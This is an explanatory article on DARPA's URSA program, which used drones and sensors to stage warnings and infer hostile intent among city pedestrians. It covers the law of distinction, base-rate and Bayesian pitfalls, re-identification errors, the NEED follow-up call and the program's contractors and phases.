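# DARPA's URSA program: using drones and sensors to tell hostile people from civilians in cities

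## The urban patrol problem and the start of URSA

Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA opened the program to bidders in May 2018. It wanted drones, ground robots and fixed sensors to find hostile people in a city and establish that they were hostile before US troops met them. The machines would watch people in the street and also prompt them to react, for instance with a spoken warning from a drone, so that software could analyze each person's response. Soldiers would supervise the machines and decide what to do about anyone the software picked out.

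### The problem as DARPA stated it

DARPA's *URSA*, the agency's public summary of the program, describes how streets and buildings hide attackers as they move and approach, in places where troops must also protect civilians. To find the attackers, US forces relied on foot patrols, which took many people and a lot of time and put the soldiers at serious risk. GCN (2018), a trade publication on government technology, reported that patrols were needed because existing technology could not effectively find snipers or hidden combatants.

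DARPA restated the difficulty in October 2020, when it invited research on Non-Escalatory Engagement to reduce Dimensionality (NEED), an effort to design ways for robots to engage people in the street without raising tensions. According to the call as given in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks NEED proposals*, a city is complex because it is dense with people and buildings, and ambiguous because adversaries hide their preparations inside everyday routines. More sensors help with the complexity by covering more of the city, but they help much less with the ambiguity, because extra footage of a man pacing outside a gate doesn't show why he is there. DARPA considered human judgment, despite its bias and faulty memory, still the most reliable way to work out who was a threat.

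Army Lt. Col. Philip Root, the program's first manager, liked to explain the problem with a traffic checkpoint. In an interview with the trade publication FCW, reprinted in Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), he described a van driving at a checkpoint at 55 miles per hour. Once the soldiers see it, they have 15 seconds (about 370 meters of road) to decide whether it is full of explosives or full of children. The van would look the same from outside in either case, so they try to learn the driver's intentions by putting out signs and flares and seeing whether the driver stops. Root wanted a patrol to have similar information about a person on foot before that person came into view.

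Root disliked hearing URSA described as a way of finding targets and preferred to think of it as a way of getting noncombatants out of the area before a patrol arrived. DARPA's summary instead emphasizes detecting hostile forces and "filtering out threats". These aims are hard to separate in practice, because both would require the software to tell hostile people from civilians. Each time it clears some people, those who remain come under more suspicion, including those with an innocent reason to stay.

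### The legal duty behind the task

The law of war limits what soldiers may do when they are unsure who is a civilian. The rule of distinction, in Article 48 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires forces to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. Under Article 50, forces must treat people as civilians when in doubt about their status. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

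The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts distinction as binding customary law, but its position on doubt has changed. When URSA began, that position was looser than the protocol's. The Defense Department maintained in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status, although attacks could not rest on hypothetical or speculative grounds. The department rewrote that passage in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise.

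US forces on the ground apply distinction through positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. A soldier has positive identification after watching a man aim a mortar at a base, but not after merely seeing a man run out of a market. "Reasonable certainty" has no set percentage, so it is hard to use as a goal for software that works with probabilities.

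DARPA's summary uses "hostile forces", "threats" and "hostile intent" interchangeably, although they differ in law. An enemy soldier is a lawful target even when he is asleep and intends nothing, while a resident who hates the patrol and screams at it is still a civilian. US rules of engagement define "hostile intent" as the threat of imminent use of force, which is much narrower than a disposition that software might infer from the way someone crosses a street. Even a system that could detect hostility accurately would resolve only part of the legal question, and a soldier would have to decide the rest.

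### Supervision and error rates

In supervised autonomy, machines move, watch and act by themselves within limits while a person oversees them and makes the serious decisions. For example, a drone might choose its own path around a building to keep a pedestrian in view, while a squad leader decides whether to send someone to stop him.

How much the software does without human approval depends on which decisions count as serious. In DARPA's summary, humans make the final decision on whether to escalate or reduce the response to a perceived threat. But in the example scenario that GCN reported, the software alerts its human supervisor only after drones have warned a person twice and one has flown directly in front of him. Root told FCW, in an interview that Defense One carried, that "at no point is the autonomy doing this on its own". His statement is consistent with the scenario only if a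 supervisor is following events well before the alert or has approved the warnings in advance.

The remaining terms describe how often such a system is right. To illustrate them all, suppose 10,000 people pass through a district in a day and ten of them are hostile.

- The base rate is the share of hostile people among all the people observed. Here it is ten in 10,000, or 0.1 percent.
- Sensitivity is the share of hostile people whom the system correctly flags. If it flags nine of the ten, its sensitivity is 90 percent.
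- Specificity is the share of harmless people whom the system correctly leaves unflagged. If it leaves 8,991 of the 9,990 harmless people unflagged, its specificity is also 90 percent.

With 90 percent on both measures, this system flags 999 harmless people. A soldier who followed up all 1,008 alerts would find a hostile person behind nine of them, fewer than one in a hundred, which is far short of reasonable certainty. Raising specificity to 99.9 percent would cut the false alarms to about ten, but slightly more than half of the alerts would still point to someone harmless.

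DARPA acknowledged this difficulty in the NEED call. Intelligence Community News reported that the agency thought AI tools could not separate threats from everyone else by passive observation alone, because threats were too rare and too many things about each person might matter. DARPA judged the whole URSA system by the change in sensitivity and specificity compared with an unaided person who only watched. This is a sensible research measure but a lenient one, because a system can beat an unaided observer and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Root seems to have had a similar standard in mind when he said in the same interview that the AI would not be right, but would be "better than the nothing we have now".

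### How DARPA started the program

DARPA runs no laboratories. It hires program managers from the military, universities and industry, usually for three to five years, and each manager builds a program around a technical problem that looks solvable in about that time. The manager publishes a call for proposals and picks several companies or laboratories, which DARPA calls performers, to work on the problem in parallel. At the end of each phase of work, the agency can drop a performer, change the goals or end the program. The limited terms keep programs moving, but a program can easily continue after the manager who conceived it has left.

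The public call usually takes the form of a Broad Agency Announcement, which describes a problem and leaves the solution to the bidders. DARPA said in a 2017 call from its Tactical Technology Office (TTO), which also housed URSA, that it often selects research this way. The office often holds a proposers' day beforehand, where bidders can learn what the agency wants and meet its staff. DARPA's *TTO Virtual Proposers Day Calls for New Ideas to Answer National Security* (2018), for instance, advertised an online event on June 6 and 7, ahead of a general call due in mid-June.

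DARPA followed the usual order and first publicized URSA in a notice for a proposers' day, DARPA-SN-18-48. Registration closed on April 25, 2018, and the event was open only to registered potential applicants, not to the press or the general public. A presolicitation followed on the website where the federal government then advertised its contracts. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Weekly Roundup 5/14/18* (2018) lists it among the news of May 7 to 13, under the name "Urban Reconnaissance and Security with Supervised Autonomy". The extra word "Security" may be a slip or a leftover from an earlier draft. GCN reported on the call for proposals the same month, describing a two-phase, 36-month effort.

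Root was already running robotics work in the Tactical Technology Office. *DARPA program blending robots in the squad to find and destroy threats* (SD Québec, 2018) quotes him, then a program manager there, about Squad X, in which Marine squads used air and ground vehicles to detect physical, electromagnetic and cyber threats. He had become the office's acting deputy director by the spring of 2019, when *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) named the four companies then under contract for URSA.

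According to GCN, DARPA wanted to fund "new algorithms and techniques to rapidly discriminate between threats and noncombatants", not new sensors, platforms (the vehicles themselves) or effectors (whatever a vehicle uses to act on its surroundings, such as a loudspeaker). To limit costs, bidders were to use existing hardware, software and simulation tools wherever they could.

The algorithms had to build up evidence about a person over time and from different sources, fast enough to help soldiers on foot. They also had to involve a human to the right degree, which DARPA left bidders to work out. And they had to handle re-identification, which means recognizing that a person seen now is the same one seen earlier, perhaps by a different sensor. Everything else depends on this, because if the software loses track of a man when he enters a building and mistakes someone leaving by the back for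 him, it attaches the evidence about the first man to the second.

DARPA was betting that the military could already see well enough and lacked only a way to infer from what it saw who was hostile. The plan's weak point was data. In an FCW interview carried by Defense One, Root said there was very little information on how people react when a drone approaches and addresses them, because nobody had tried it. He said the social science would have to develop alongside the machine learning, and added, "I'm not convinced that it's going to work."

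### What earlier DARPA programs had left to soldiers

DARPA had already worked on urban drone reconnaissance in the 2000s, when Northrop Grumman developed the Heterogeneous Urban Reconnaissance, Surveillance and Target Acquisition Team, or HURT, for the agency. According to Robinson's article for the armed forces communications association AFCEA, HURT coordinated the delivery of video from low-flying drones and other reconnaissance assets to troops in built-up neighborhoods. Marines tried it during an urban combat exercise at Twentynine Palms, California, where one Marine could direct several kinds of drone from a tablet while another stood guard. The autonomous part was the scheduling software, which set priorities when many requests came in at once.

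DARPA launched Fast Lightweight Autonomy to develop algorithms that would let small drones navigate rooms, stairways and corridors quickly without a remote pilot (DARPA, 2014). The drones were to be small enough to enter through an open window. DARPA reported in *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) that researchers had finished a second round of flight tests in simulated urban surroundings by July 2018, two months after the URSA call. Suggested uses included scouting a hostile part of a city before a mission and searching damaged buildings for earthquake survivors, neither of which requires a drone to assess the intent of the people it encounters.

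Other DARPA projects came somewhat closer to URSA's subject. In a March 2018 conference briefing, Urban (2018), a special assistant to DARPA's director, presented a program in which teams of drones would find, track, identify and engage targets under established rules of engagement. The briefing's timeline of DARPA's AI research also includes Mind's Eye, an attempt to have cameras recognize human actions. But identifying a known type of target, or recognizing that someone is digging, is easier than working out why that person is digging.

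Unlike HURT and Fast Lightweight Autonomy, URSA set out to judge people's intentions, and it proposed to do so partly by provoking a response. A Marine could get a view of a rooftop from HURT, but he had to decide for himself whether the man standing there was a lookout or had gone up to hang laundry.

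## How staged interactions are meant to reveal hostile intent

DARPA planned to judge people's intentions through staged interactions, in which a drone or robot does something, such as giving a spoken warning, and software observes how a person responds. DARPA documents also call these "engagements", and Root called them "probes". Two men walking toward a base may look the same on camera, but if a drone tells both of them to stop and only one does, the difference gives the software information that more footage would not have supplied. How much this information reveals about intent depends on how often harmless people also keep walking, and Root admitted there was hardly any data on that.

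### The traffic checkpoint as a model

Root took the idea from traffic checkpoints. He said in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* that URSA would "replicate a traffic control point, but do so in the wild".

In the example of a speeding van that Root gave Williams, the soldiers begin with a stop sign. If the driver speeds past it, they may send up a flare or fire warning shots, depending on their rules of engagement. Each signal gives the driver a chance to turn back, and if he doesn't, the soldiers gain some information about his intent. Root cautioned that a van full of children might run one stop sign or even several, but said that at some point the soldiers conclude that the driver has "failed a number of tests".

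A checkpoint suits this method because it leaves a driver few options. The road leads to the soldiers, and almost everyone knows what a stop sign means. Pedestrians have no similar convention for how to respond when a drone speaks to them.

Even at checkpoints, ignoring signals has been poor evidence of hostile intent. In 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, then the commander in Afghanistan, discussed "escalation of force" incidents, in which soldiers use increasing force against someone who does not respond to warnings. According to the transcript in Talking Points Memo's *Gen. McChrystal*, he knew of no case in more than nine months in which his forces had hurt someone this way and then found a bomb or weapons in the vehicle. Many of the vehicles carried families. McChrystal thought the drivers might not have known how to respond, or might have panicked at a warning shot. His remark means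 that failing to respond to warnings was a very weak sign of being a bomber. It doesn't mean that no bombers came, because the records would probably list a bomber who reached the checkpoint under attacks.

A harmless driver can fail to heed repeated warnings, as a case from Iraq shows. The Sociable's *Pentagon wants autonomous surveillance vehicles that can distinguish friend from foe* describes a vehicle carrying 11 civilians that approached a checkpoint at Hurricane Point in June 2005. The driver disregarded hand and arm signals, then warning shots, and kept accelerating. Soldiers fired at the grill to disable the vehicle, then at the driver, killing seven people, including two children.

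Soldiers also read hostility into behavior that was not a response to any signal. Gregory (2019), in *Dangerous feelings*, reviewed 154 declassified reports of checkpoint incidents. In one, soldiers shot a man who was wandering in the road with a potato they mistook for a grenade. In another, they pursued and shot a man who had made a "suspicious U-turn". Investigators found that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement in 119 of the incidents and broken them in only five. Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous*, a summary of the same research, reports that civilians were also killed for avoiding eye contact or becoming agitated. Gregory argues that soldiers already regarded men of military age as dangerous before they did anything. A drone does not fear for its life, which might help, but its software would still have to learn what hostile behavior looks like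 from somebody's examples.

### The person at the intersection

DARPA gave bidders an example of how URSA might apply the checkpoint method on a street, which Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* reports in full. The evidence at each step of the example is weaker than it first appears.

1. A fixed sensor near an overseas base detects someone crossing an intersection toward the base, outside the normal pedestrian routes. The software now has a location, a direction and a small oddity. People cut corners in every city, and this one may be late for work.
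2. A drone with a loudspeaker delivers a warning, and the person runs into a neighboring building. He evidently noticed the drone. DARPA did not give the wording of the warning, but Root suggested to Williams that a drone might advise people to go to the nearest building. In that case, running indoors would be obedience.
3. Later, someone comes out of a different door at the opposite end of the building. The software confirms that it is the same person and sends a second drone. This re-identification adds nothing about his intentions. It only connects what he does next with what he did before. Even if the match is right, he may have used the far door because it was on his way.
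4. The second drone determines that he is again heading toward a restricted area. The warning hasn't changed his destination, which counts against him if he understood it. He may not speak the language, or may not know where the restricted area begins.
5. The drone sets off a nonlethal flash-bang at a safe distance to get his attention, then gives a sterner warning. By now he has almost certainly noticed that something is happening. But a deaf man would see the flash and miss the words, and the bang could leave anyone too shaken to take them in.
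6. A third drone flies directly in front of him and shines an eye-safe laser dot on him. His gait and direction stay the same. This is the strongest evidence in the sequence, because it doesn't depend on his hearing. Still, a laser dot has no agreed meaning, and a person who is confused or desperate to get home might also keep walking.
7. The software alerts the human supervisor and summarizes its observations, the warnings, the person's responses and his current location. DARPA ended the example there, without saying whether he was hostile.

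The supervisor's decision would depend heavily on the wording of that summary. A report that a man "ignored two warnings" implies that he heard and understood them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who advised the program on ethics, told Defense One that he was less comfortable with automation that makes judgments than with automation that presents facts. DARPA later dropped its aim of having the software discern intent by itself, according to *Dentro de la desordenada ética de hacer la guerra con las máquinas*, an MIT Technology Review article on the site of Argentina's defense university.

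Root told Defense One that the system would rely on autonomy while suspicion was low and return to closer human control as suspicion grew. In DARPA's example, a drone sets off an explosive device near a pedestrian before the alert reaches the supervisor.

### How much an ignored warning proves

The performers "just want a number", Root told Williams. The standard way to get one from a series of responses is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

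posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of response 1 × likelihood ratio of response 2 × …

The prior odds are the odds that a person is hostile before any test, and the posterior odds are the odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely a response is from a hostile person as from a harmless one. If both are equally likely to respond that way, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

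As an illustration with invented figures, suppose one person in 1,000 is hostile, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 80 percent of hostile people ignore a warning, compared with 20 percent of harmless people. An ignored warning then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If someone ignores three warnings independently, the odds that he is hostile are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 999, a probability of about 6 percent. That is about sixty times the initial probability, but he is still very probably harmless. He would have to ignore five warnings independently to be slightly more likely hostile than harmless.

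Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that a harmless person who ignored the first warning is no more likely than any other harmless person to ignore the next. The failures aren't independent if harmless people ignore the first warning because they are deaf, since they will ignore the others for the same reason. The three failures then count as one at most, which gives odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4 percent. Software that multiplied by 64 anyway would overstate that probability fifteenfold.

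Even a few people who can't hear the drone make the test much less informative. Suppose 2 percent of harmless people can never hear it, the rest ignore each warning independently, and one harmless person in five overall still fails to respond to any single warning. The probability that someone who fails to respond three times is hostile is then about 2 percent instead of 6. Roughly three quarters of the harmless people who fail all three times couldn't hear the warnings.

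Root replied that if someone was deaf or the street was noisy, a drone might instead put a laser on the ground to confirm that the person could see it. Deafness can't explain why someone disregards a light, but other causes could, such as not understanding what the drone's operators want. Root also suggested a popping sound, to which combatants and noncombatants might respond differently. He presumably meant that fighters react to gunfire in trained ways, but residents of a city at war also learn to take cover.

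In the same FCW interview, Root made a much stronger claim. He said a patrol would give noncombatants every opportunity to leave, and "Anyone left would then have hostile intent." That could be true only if every harmless person left. But Root had just conceded that not all of them could, and shortly afterward he said that anyone still outside might have "a really good reason" and need not be hostile. FCW condensed the interview, so he may have originally stated the claim less bluntly.

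A simple calculation supports his qualification. At the same invented base rate of one hostile person in 1,000, if a warning clears 95 percent of the harmless people from the street and the hostile person stays, about 50 harmless people remain. Each person still outside then has about a 2 percent chance of being hostile, even though the warning worked very well.

### Anger, fear and indifference

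A harmless person may react aggressively to a drone. Root said he wasn't sure anyone could react with anything but anger to a drone buzzing in their face, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at it. He added that in real interrogations, angry suspects are often innocent people furious at being caught up in the affair.

Experiments on accusations support him. In *Anger Damns the Innocent*, DeCelles, Adams and colleagues (2021) found that observers treated a suspect's anger as a sign of guilt, as did fraud investigators and auditors. Observers also tended to see guilt in people who stayed silent. But people were angrier when accused falsely than when accused accurately. A supervisor watching drone video could easily make the same mistake and hold a shouting man's anger against him when it should count in his favor.

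In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers caution that anger does not prove innocence and that guilty people may sometimes fake it, although they saw no evidence of this in their studies. A drone in an occupied city also differs from an accusation in an experiment, because a hostile resident has many reasons to be angry with it. Without data from such encounters, URSA's developers could not know whether the likelihood ratio for anger was above or below 1.

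The drones might also terrorize the population, as Root acknowledged. "We could absolutely make the situation worse," he told Williams. His safeguard was to probe only people who were already under some suspicion, and to use harsher probes only when the case warranted them. That is difficult in a crowd, where a loudspeaker or a flash-bang reaches everyone nearby. People also run because others are running. If fifty people flee a square, one may have taken fright and the rest followed, and software that scored each person separately would misinterpret their behavior.

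But many people hardly react to robots at all. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot in city streets, most passersby who noticed the robot turned their heads to watch it but didn't slow down. An unchanged gait, the last piece of evidence in DARPA's example, was the usual response, although this robot was not ordering anyone to stop. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), in which researchers walked beside delivery robots in crowded streets in Seoul, found that people consistently gave way to the robots. Some also touched them, fiddled with their antennas or opened the food compartments of parked ones. Near a military base, software might classify this curiosity as tampering.

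Research on obedience to robots comes closer to URSA's problem, but much of it concerns requests that people can safely refuse, whereas refusing a drone's order near a base could get someone shot. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), for example, a short or tall robot brought participants a tablet and asked them to fill out a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers counted how many questions they agreed to answer.

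*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg and Wagner, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on compliance with robots, which had mixed results. In one, people obeyed a robot security guard more often when it seemed more humanlike, but in several others a humanlike appearance made no difference. A robot's apparent authority increased compliance in one experiment and reduced it in another.

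In one experiment, 150 men played a school shooter in virtual reality, most of them with robots trying to interfere. Robots that moved into the shooter's path with a siren, flashing lights and smoke cut the number of victims by 46.6 percent compared with no robots. In pilot runs, however, participants rarely noticed a robot that followed five meters behind them, even when it used its siren and lights. The players were absorbed in a violent game, so the result may not apply to a street, but it suggests that a person who doesn't respond to a robot may have failed to notice it rather than chosen to ignore it.

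### NEED and the search for gentler tests

By October 2020, when it issued the NEED call, DARPA had turned against the checkpoint model. According to the text quoted by The Sociable, every act of noncompliance at a checkpoint brings a more aggressive response. DARPA wrote that even an audio hail was escalatory, because it changed how local people behaved and increased "the chance of false positives". By that standard, the drone's use of a loudspeaker in the 2018 example was already escalatory, even before it set off the flash-bang.

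DARPA still didn't want to go back to just watching, because threats were rare and many features of a person and a scene might matter (the "dimensionality" in NEED's name). A camera trained on a man at a bus stop records his clothes, bag, posture and the direction of his gaze, and many innocent explanations fit any combination of them. A staged interaction reduces the problem to one question with a few possible answers. Threats are still rare, so those answers have to differ sharply between hostile and harmless people.

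DARPA wanted a library of staged interactions for drones and ground vehicles. Each had to be non-escalatory or de-escalatory. Intelligence Community News defines the first as not increasing tensions between or within populations, and the second as actively decreasing them. Route Fifty reported that each applicant had to describe ten interactions aimed at threats such as setting an ambush, stoking violence, smuggling, or planting explosives.

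For each interaction, applicants had to specify its purpose, the type of vehicle, the estimated level of escalation, the responses they expected and how the vehicle would detect them. The software could recognize only fairly simple behavior, such as a person's pose, whether they were running or standing, and whether they complied with a request to turn around. DARPA planned to try the interactions in URSA's testbed. Having applicants name the expected responses beforehand was a sensible precaution, since the checkpoint reports show how easily people read hostility into whatever a suspect does.

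In Route Fifty's example, someone loitering near an installation may be watching it or waiting for a bus. A vehicle parks so that it blocks his view. If he moves to where he can see the installation again, he was probably watching it, and if he stays seated, he was probably waiting for the bus. This is a better test than a shouted warning because it works on someone who is deaf or doesn't speak the language, and he doesn't have to know that anyone is testing him.

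The test still has weaknesses. A harmless man waiting for a bus might also move to see whether it was coming, and a patient lookout might sit still until the vehicle left. The test would be more convincing if the vehicle sometimes blocked the view of the road instead of the installation, to see whether his reaction depended on which view he lost. The maneuver might also escalate the situation. Root had told Williams the year before that a ground robot entering someone's personal space was "not going to elicit a positive response".

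### Enemies who learn to comply

Hostile people can also obey a drone's warnings. Drones would repeat these warnings in public every day, so fighters would have the time and motive to learn which responses attracted attention. If they learned to ignore warnings only as often as civilians did, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and the test would not help tell the two groups apart. If they ignored warnings less often than civilians, ignoring one would become evidence that a person was not hostile.

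Designers of robot patrols face a related problem because intruders can study the patrol routes. McClurg and Wagner cite an algorithm that counters this by making the patrols partly random. Varying a drone's orders would help much less, because the safe response to almost any order is to obey it. NEED's view-blocking test would work better, at least until fighters recognized it.

Root did not raise this objection in either of his 2019 interviews. At McChrystal's 2010 meeting with troops, according to Talking Points Memo, a soldier proposed explaining to local communities which behavior the soldiers found threatening, and McChrystal welcomed the idea. Fewer civilians would then fail the tests by accident, but the explanation would also strengthen the objection, because fighters living among those civilians would hear it too.

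Obeying a drone disrupts some attackers' plans. A bomber who turns north when a drone tells him to is no longer walking toward the gate, so the warning has protected the base without identifying him. That fits Root's hope of keeping people out of a patrol's way better than it fits DARPA's goal of positive identification. The warning does very little against a lookout counting patrols from a doorway, who can go inside when the drone asks him to and keep counting from the window.

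## Building and testing the system: tasks, teams and phases

Before software can assess how someone responds to a warning, it has to find him in a video image, follow him down the street and recognize what he does. An early mistake affects every later step. DARPA said URSA required "significant advances in active sensing, behavior understanding, and autonomous decision making", according to The National Interest's *The Pentagon Has a Plan to Use Robots to Patrol Cities*. The agency hired several companies to attempt this work and kept one team after the first phase.

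### From video to an alert

The first step is detection, in which a neural network trained on labeled images draws a box around each part of a video frame that probably shows a person. The developers choose how confident the network must be before a box counts. If they set this threshold too low, the software mistakes shop mannequins for pedestrians, but raising it too far makes the software miss a man standing behind a parked car.

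Tracking then joins the boxes from successive frames into a path. The software typically uses a person's speed and direction to predict where they will be in the next frame, then looks for a box near that spot. If two people pass behind a bus together, the software may swap their paths when they come out.

When the software loses track of someone who has gone indoors or left a camera's view, it needs re-identification, which means matching new images of that person to earlier ones. A common method uses a neural network that turns each image of a person into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images of the same person. The numbers depend heavily on clothing and build, so a man who takes off his jacket indoors becomes harder to match.

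Kitware, a software company, was responsible for detection, re-identification and activity recognition in URSA's second phase. It planned to combine fixed cameras on the ground with cameras on drones and ground robots. This mixture makes it harder to match images of the same person, since a street camera may record a man's face and shirt while a drone overhead records only his hair and shoulders. Kitware also described processing data on board the vehicles. That reduces the need to send video over a radio link, which an enemy could jam, but a small drone can't carry the computers needed to run the largest neural networks.

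Activity recognition usually begins by estimating where a person's joints are. From a sequence of postures, the software can label someone as standing, running or turning around, which is about as much as DARPA expected of it in the NEED call. To judge whether someone obeyed a drone's command, the software must also time the movement accurately, because a person who turned around a second before the command was not responding to it.

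The software then combines its observations over time, and it has to count those in a person's favor as well as those against him. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 80 percent of hostile people and 20 percent of harmless people ignore any one warning. Then 20 percent of hostile people and 80 percent of harmless people heed it, so a heeded warning has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and cancels an ignored one. Software that recorded only ignored warnings would eventually make almost anyone it kept testing look hostile. A harmless person with an independent 20 percent chance of ignoring each warning has about a two-in-three chance of ignoring at least one of five.

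Next, the system has to choose which vehicle to send and what that vehicle should do. A standard approach estimates how much each possible action would reduce the uncertainty about a person and weighs that against drawbacks such as battery use and the alarm the action may cause. Sometimes the best choice is to wait. GCN reported that URSA would measure responses to natural stimuli as well as created ones, so a passing siren might provide a test without a drone having to broadcast anything.

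Finally, the software alerts the human supervisor when the evidence against someone passes a set threshold. That threshold determines how many harmless people the supervisor has to consider and how many hostile people the software fails to report.

### How one wrong match spoils two records

A re-identification error does more damage than most mistakes because it transfers one person's whole history to another. Suppose again that one person in 1,000 is hostile and that each ignored warning multiplies the odds by 4. A man in a gray jacket ignores two warnings and walks into an apartment building. The odds that he is hostile are now 16 to 999. A plumber in a gray jacket then leaves by the back door, and the software mistakes him for the first man and gives him the same odds.

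The plumber then misses a warning because of the traffic noise. His own behavior justifies odds of 4 to 999, or a probability of about 0.4 percent. The software gives him 64 to 999, or about 6 percent. When the first man comes out, the software treats him as a new person and starts him again at 1 to 999, so the mistake also erases the evidence against him.

Such errors become likely when many people use the same door. Suppose the software has a 2 percent chance of wrongly matching any given stranger to the man, and 30 strangers leave the building before he does. If the errors are independent, the chance that it matches at least one of them to him is about 45 percent.

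Software can limit the damage by including the uncertainty of a match in its later calculations. If it estimates a 70 percent chance that the match is correct, it can give the plumber a weighted average of the first man's probability and a stranger's, or about 1.1 percent before the plumber misses his own warning. The supervisor would also need to see that uncertainty. In DARPA's intersection example, the software simply "confirms it is the same person", and its summary to the supervisor combines the behavior seen before and after the match.

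### Schedule, money and companies

According to the financial blog Zero Hedge (2018), Phase 1 of the 36-month program would begin in the first quarter of fiscal year 2019 (October to December 2018) and continue into the second half of fiscal 2020. Phase 2 would run from the third quarter of 2020 through the second quarter of 2022. The blog is a weak source on a federal program, but its dates fit later reports. Williams reported that DARPA awarded the contracts in December and January, and Root said the first phase would last 18 months, which would take it to the middle of 2020.

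Williams listed four companies:

- Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering laboratory in Massachusetts known for its navigation systems
- Scientific Systems Company, which develops software for autonomous vehicles
- SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California
- Soar Technology, or SoarTech, a Michigan company whose AI work draws on models of human reasoning

Their contracts totaled $22.6 million, an average of $5.65 million each. Williams attributed that total to the broad agency announcement, but DARPA published the announcement months before it awarded any contracts. The figure may come from an award notice that DARPA added later, or it may be the amount the agency planned to spend.

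DARPA's budget request from a few months earlier contains a possible forerunner of URSA. The land systems part of *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) doesn't list URSA, but it includes a program called Persistent Deterrence in Urban Environments, with $5 million for fiscal 2018 and $15 million for fiscal 2019. Its air and ground robots would openly watch a district that troops had already cleared, much as police patrol a neighborhood to discourage crime. They would escalate their use of force according to the level of hostilities and the confidence that someone was "engaged in nefarious behavior".

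The deterrence program resembles URSA in its timing and in the idea of escalating as suspicion grows. But it was meant to hold ground without soldiers, and DARPA planned to start developing lethal and nonlethal capabilities for the program's aircraft in fiscal 2019. URSA's call for proposals excluded new effectors and focused on telling people apart. DARPA may have turned one program into the other, or both may have come from the same interest in urban fighting, so the $20 million can't safely count as URSA's budget.

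Root told Williams that he expected the companies to run experiments throughout Phase 1, in simulation, in augmented reality and in the field, and to finish with "real social science experiments with robotics". The program's behavioral psychologists had models of how people respond but lacked data on encounters with drones, which simulation couldn't supply. The programmer decides how often a simulated pedestrian ignores a warning, so simulation can test whether drones keep a person in view but can't show what a real person's response means.

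### The Phase 1 test

The National Interest reported that the goal for the first phase was to identify 12 of 20 enemy combatants, a sensitivity of 60 percent. The combatants would be mixed with 20 civilians in an area of urban terrain about the size of a football field.

The goal means little without a limit on false alarms, and The National Interest doesn't mention one. Software that flagged everybody would find all 20 combatants. Software that flagged 60 percent of people at random would, on average, flag 12 combatants and 12 civilians. DARPA may well have set a limit in its full requirements, since it wanted to tell the two groups apart.

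Even with a reasonable limit, the test is much easier than screening people on a street because half the people in it are hostile. The table assumes a specificity of 90 percent in both settings and keeps the sensitivity at 60 percent.

| | Phase 1 test | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people | 20 | 1 |
| Harmless people | 20 | 999 |
| Hostile people flagged, on average | 12 | 0.6 |
| Harmless people flagged, on average | 2 | about 100 |
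| Share of flagged people who are hostile | 86 percent | 0.6 percent |

The software is equally good in both columns. Being flagged multiplies the odds that a person is hostile by six, which takes them from 1 to 1 up to 6 to 1 in the test, but only from 1 to 999 up to 6 to 999 on the street. The difference in starting odds also affects staged interactions. If a single ignored warning has a likelihood ratio of 4, anyone who ignores one in the test is 80 percent likely to be hostile. On the street, even five ignored warnings were barely enough to pass 50 percent.

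A system with 60 percent sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.94 percent, or a false-alarm rate of about 0.06 percent, for half of its flags on this street to be correct. A test with 20 civilians is far too small to show that. If the software flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). Showing that the rate was below 0.06 percent would take about 5,000 civilians without one false alarm, which means running the test 250 times with different people each time.

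The software also has fewer chances to lose track of someone on a football field than in a district. And people playing combatants in an exercise have to act on somebody's idea of how combatants behave. If the developers trained their software on the same idea, it would do better in the exercise than against real fighters.

The test was still a reasonable place to start. If only one person in 1,000 had been hostile, the companies would have needed enormous exercises to observe more than a few hostile responses. An even split also gives the most information about both groups for a given number of people. But the developers would have to reset the alert level before using the software anywhere else, because evidence that justifies an alert in a half-hostile crowd is far too weak to justify one on an ordinary street.

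### From several teams to one

Root expected each company to demonstrate its approach at the end of Phase 1, after which DARPA would keep "about two". According to Kitware, however, only one of the three Phase 1 teams, led by SoarTech, went on to Phase 2. Kitware was a subcontractor on that team, along with Michigan Tech Research Institute and Threat Tec.

Kitware counted three teams, but Root described four performers in 2019. One of the four may have left or joined another team before the phase ended. That seems more likely than one company having a supporting job and no team of its own, because Root expected a demonstration from "each of the performers". Root was speaking near the start, while Kitware was writing afterward and had reason to know how many competitors its team had faced. Neither account mentions a departure, so this is a guess.

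With only SoarTech's team in the more realistic trials, DARPA had no rival system to compare with SoarTech's design and expose any weaknesses. DARPA might have chosen a single team because SoarTech's was clearly the best or because it couldn't afford two. Kitware calls its team's Phase 1 performance successful but doesn't say how many combatants the system found or how many civilians it flagged.

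SoarTech, the prime contractor, was responsible for the overall effort. Kitware doesn't describe what the other two subcontractors did. Michigan Tech Research Institute specializes in remote sensing, so it may have worked on the sensors. Threat Tec, which helps train soldiers by portraying enemy forces, may have worked on realistic hostile behavior.

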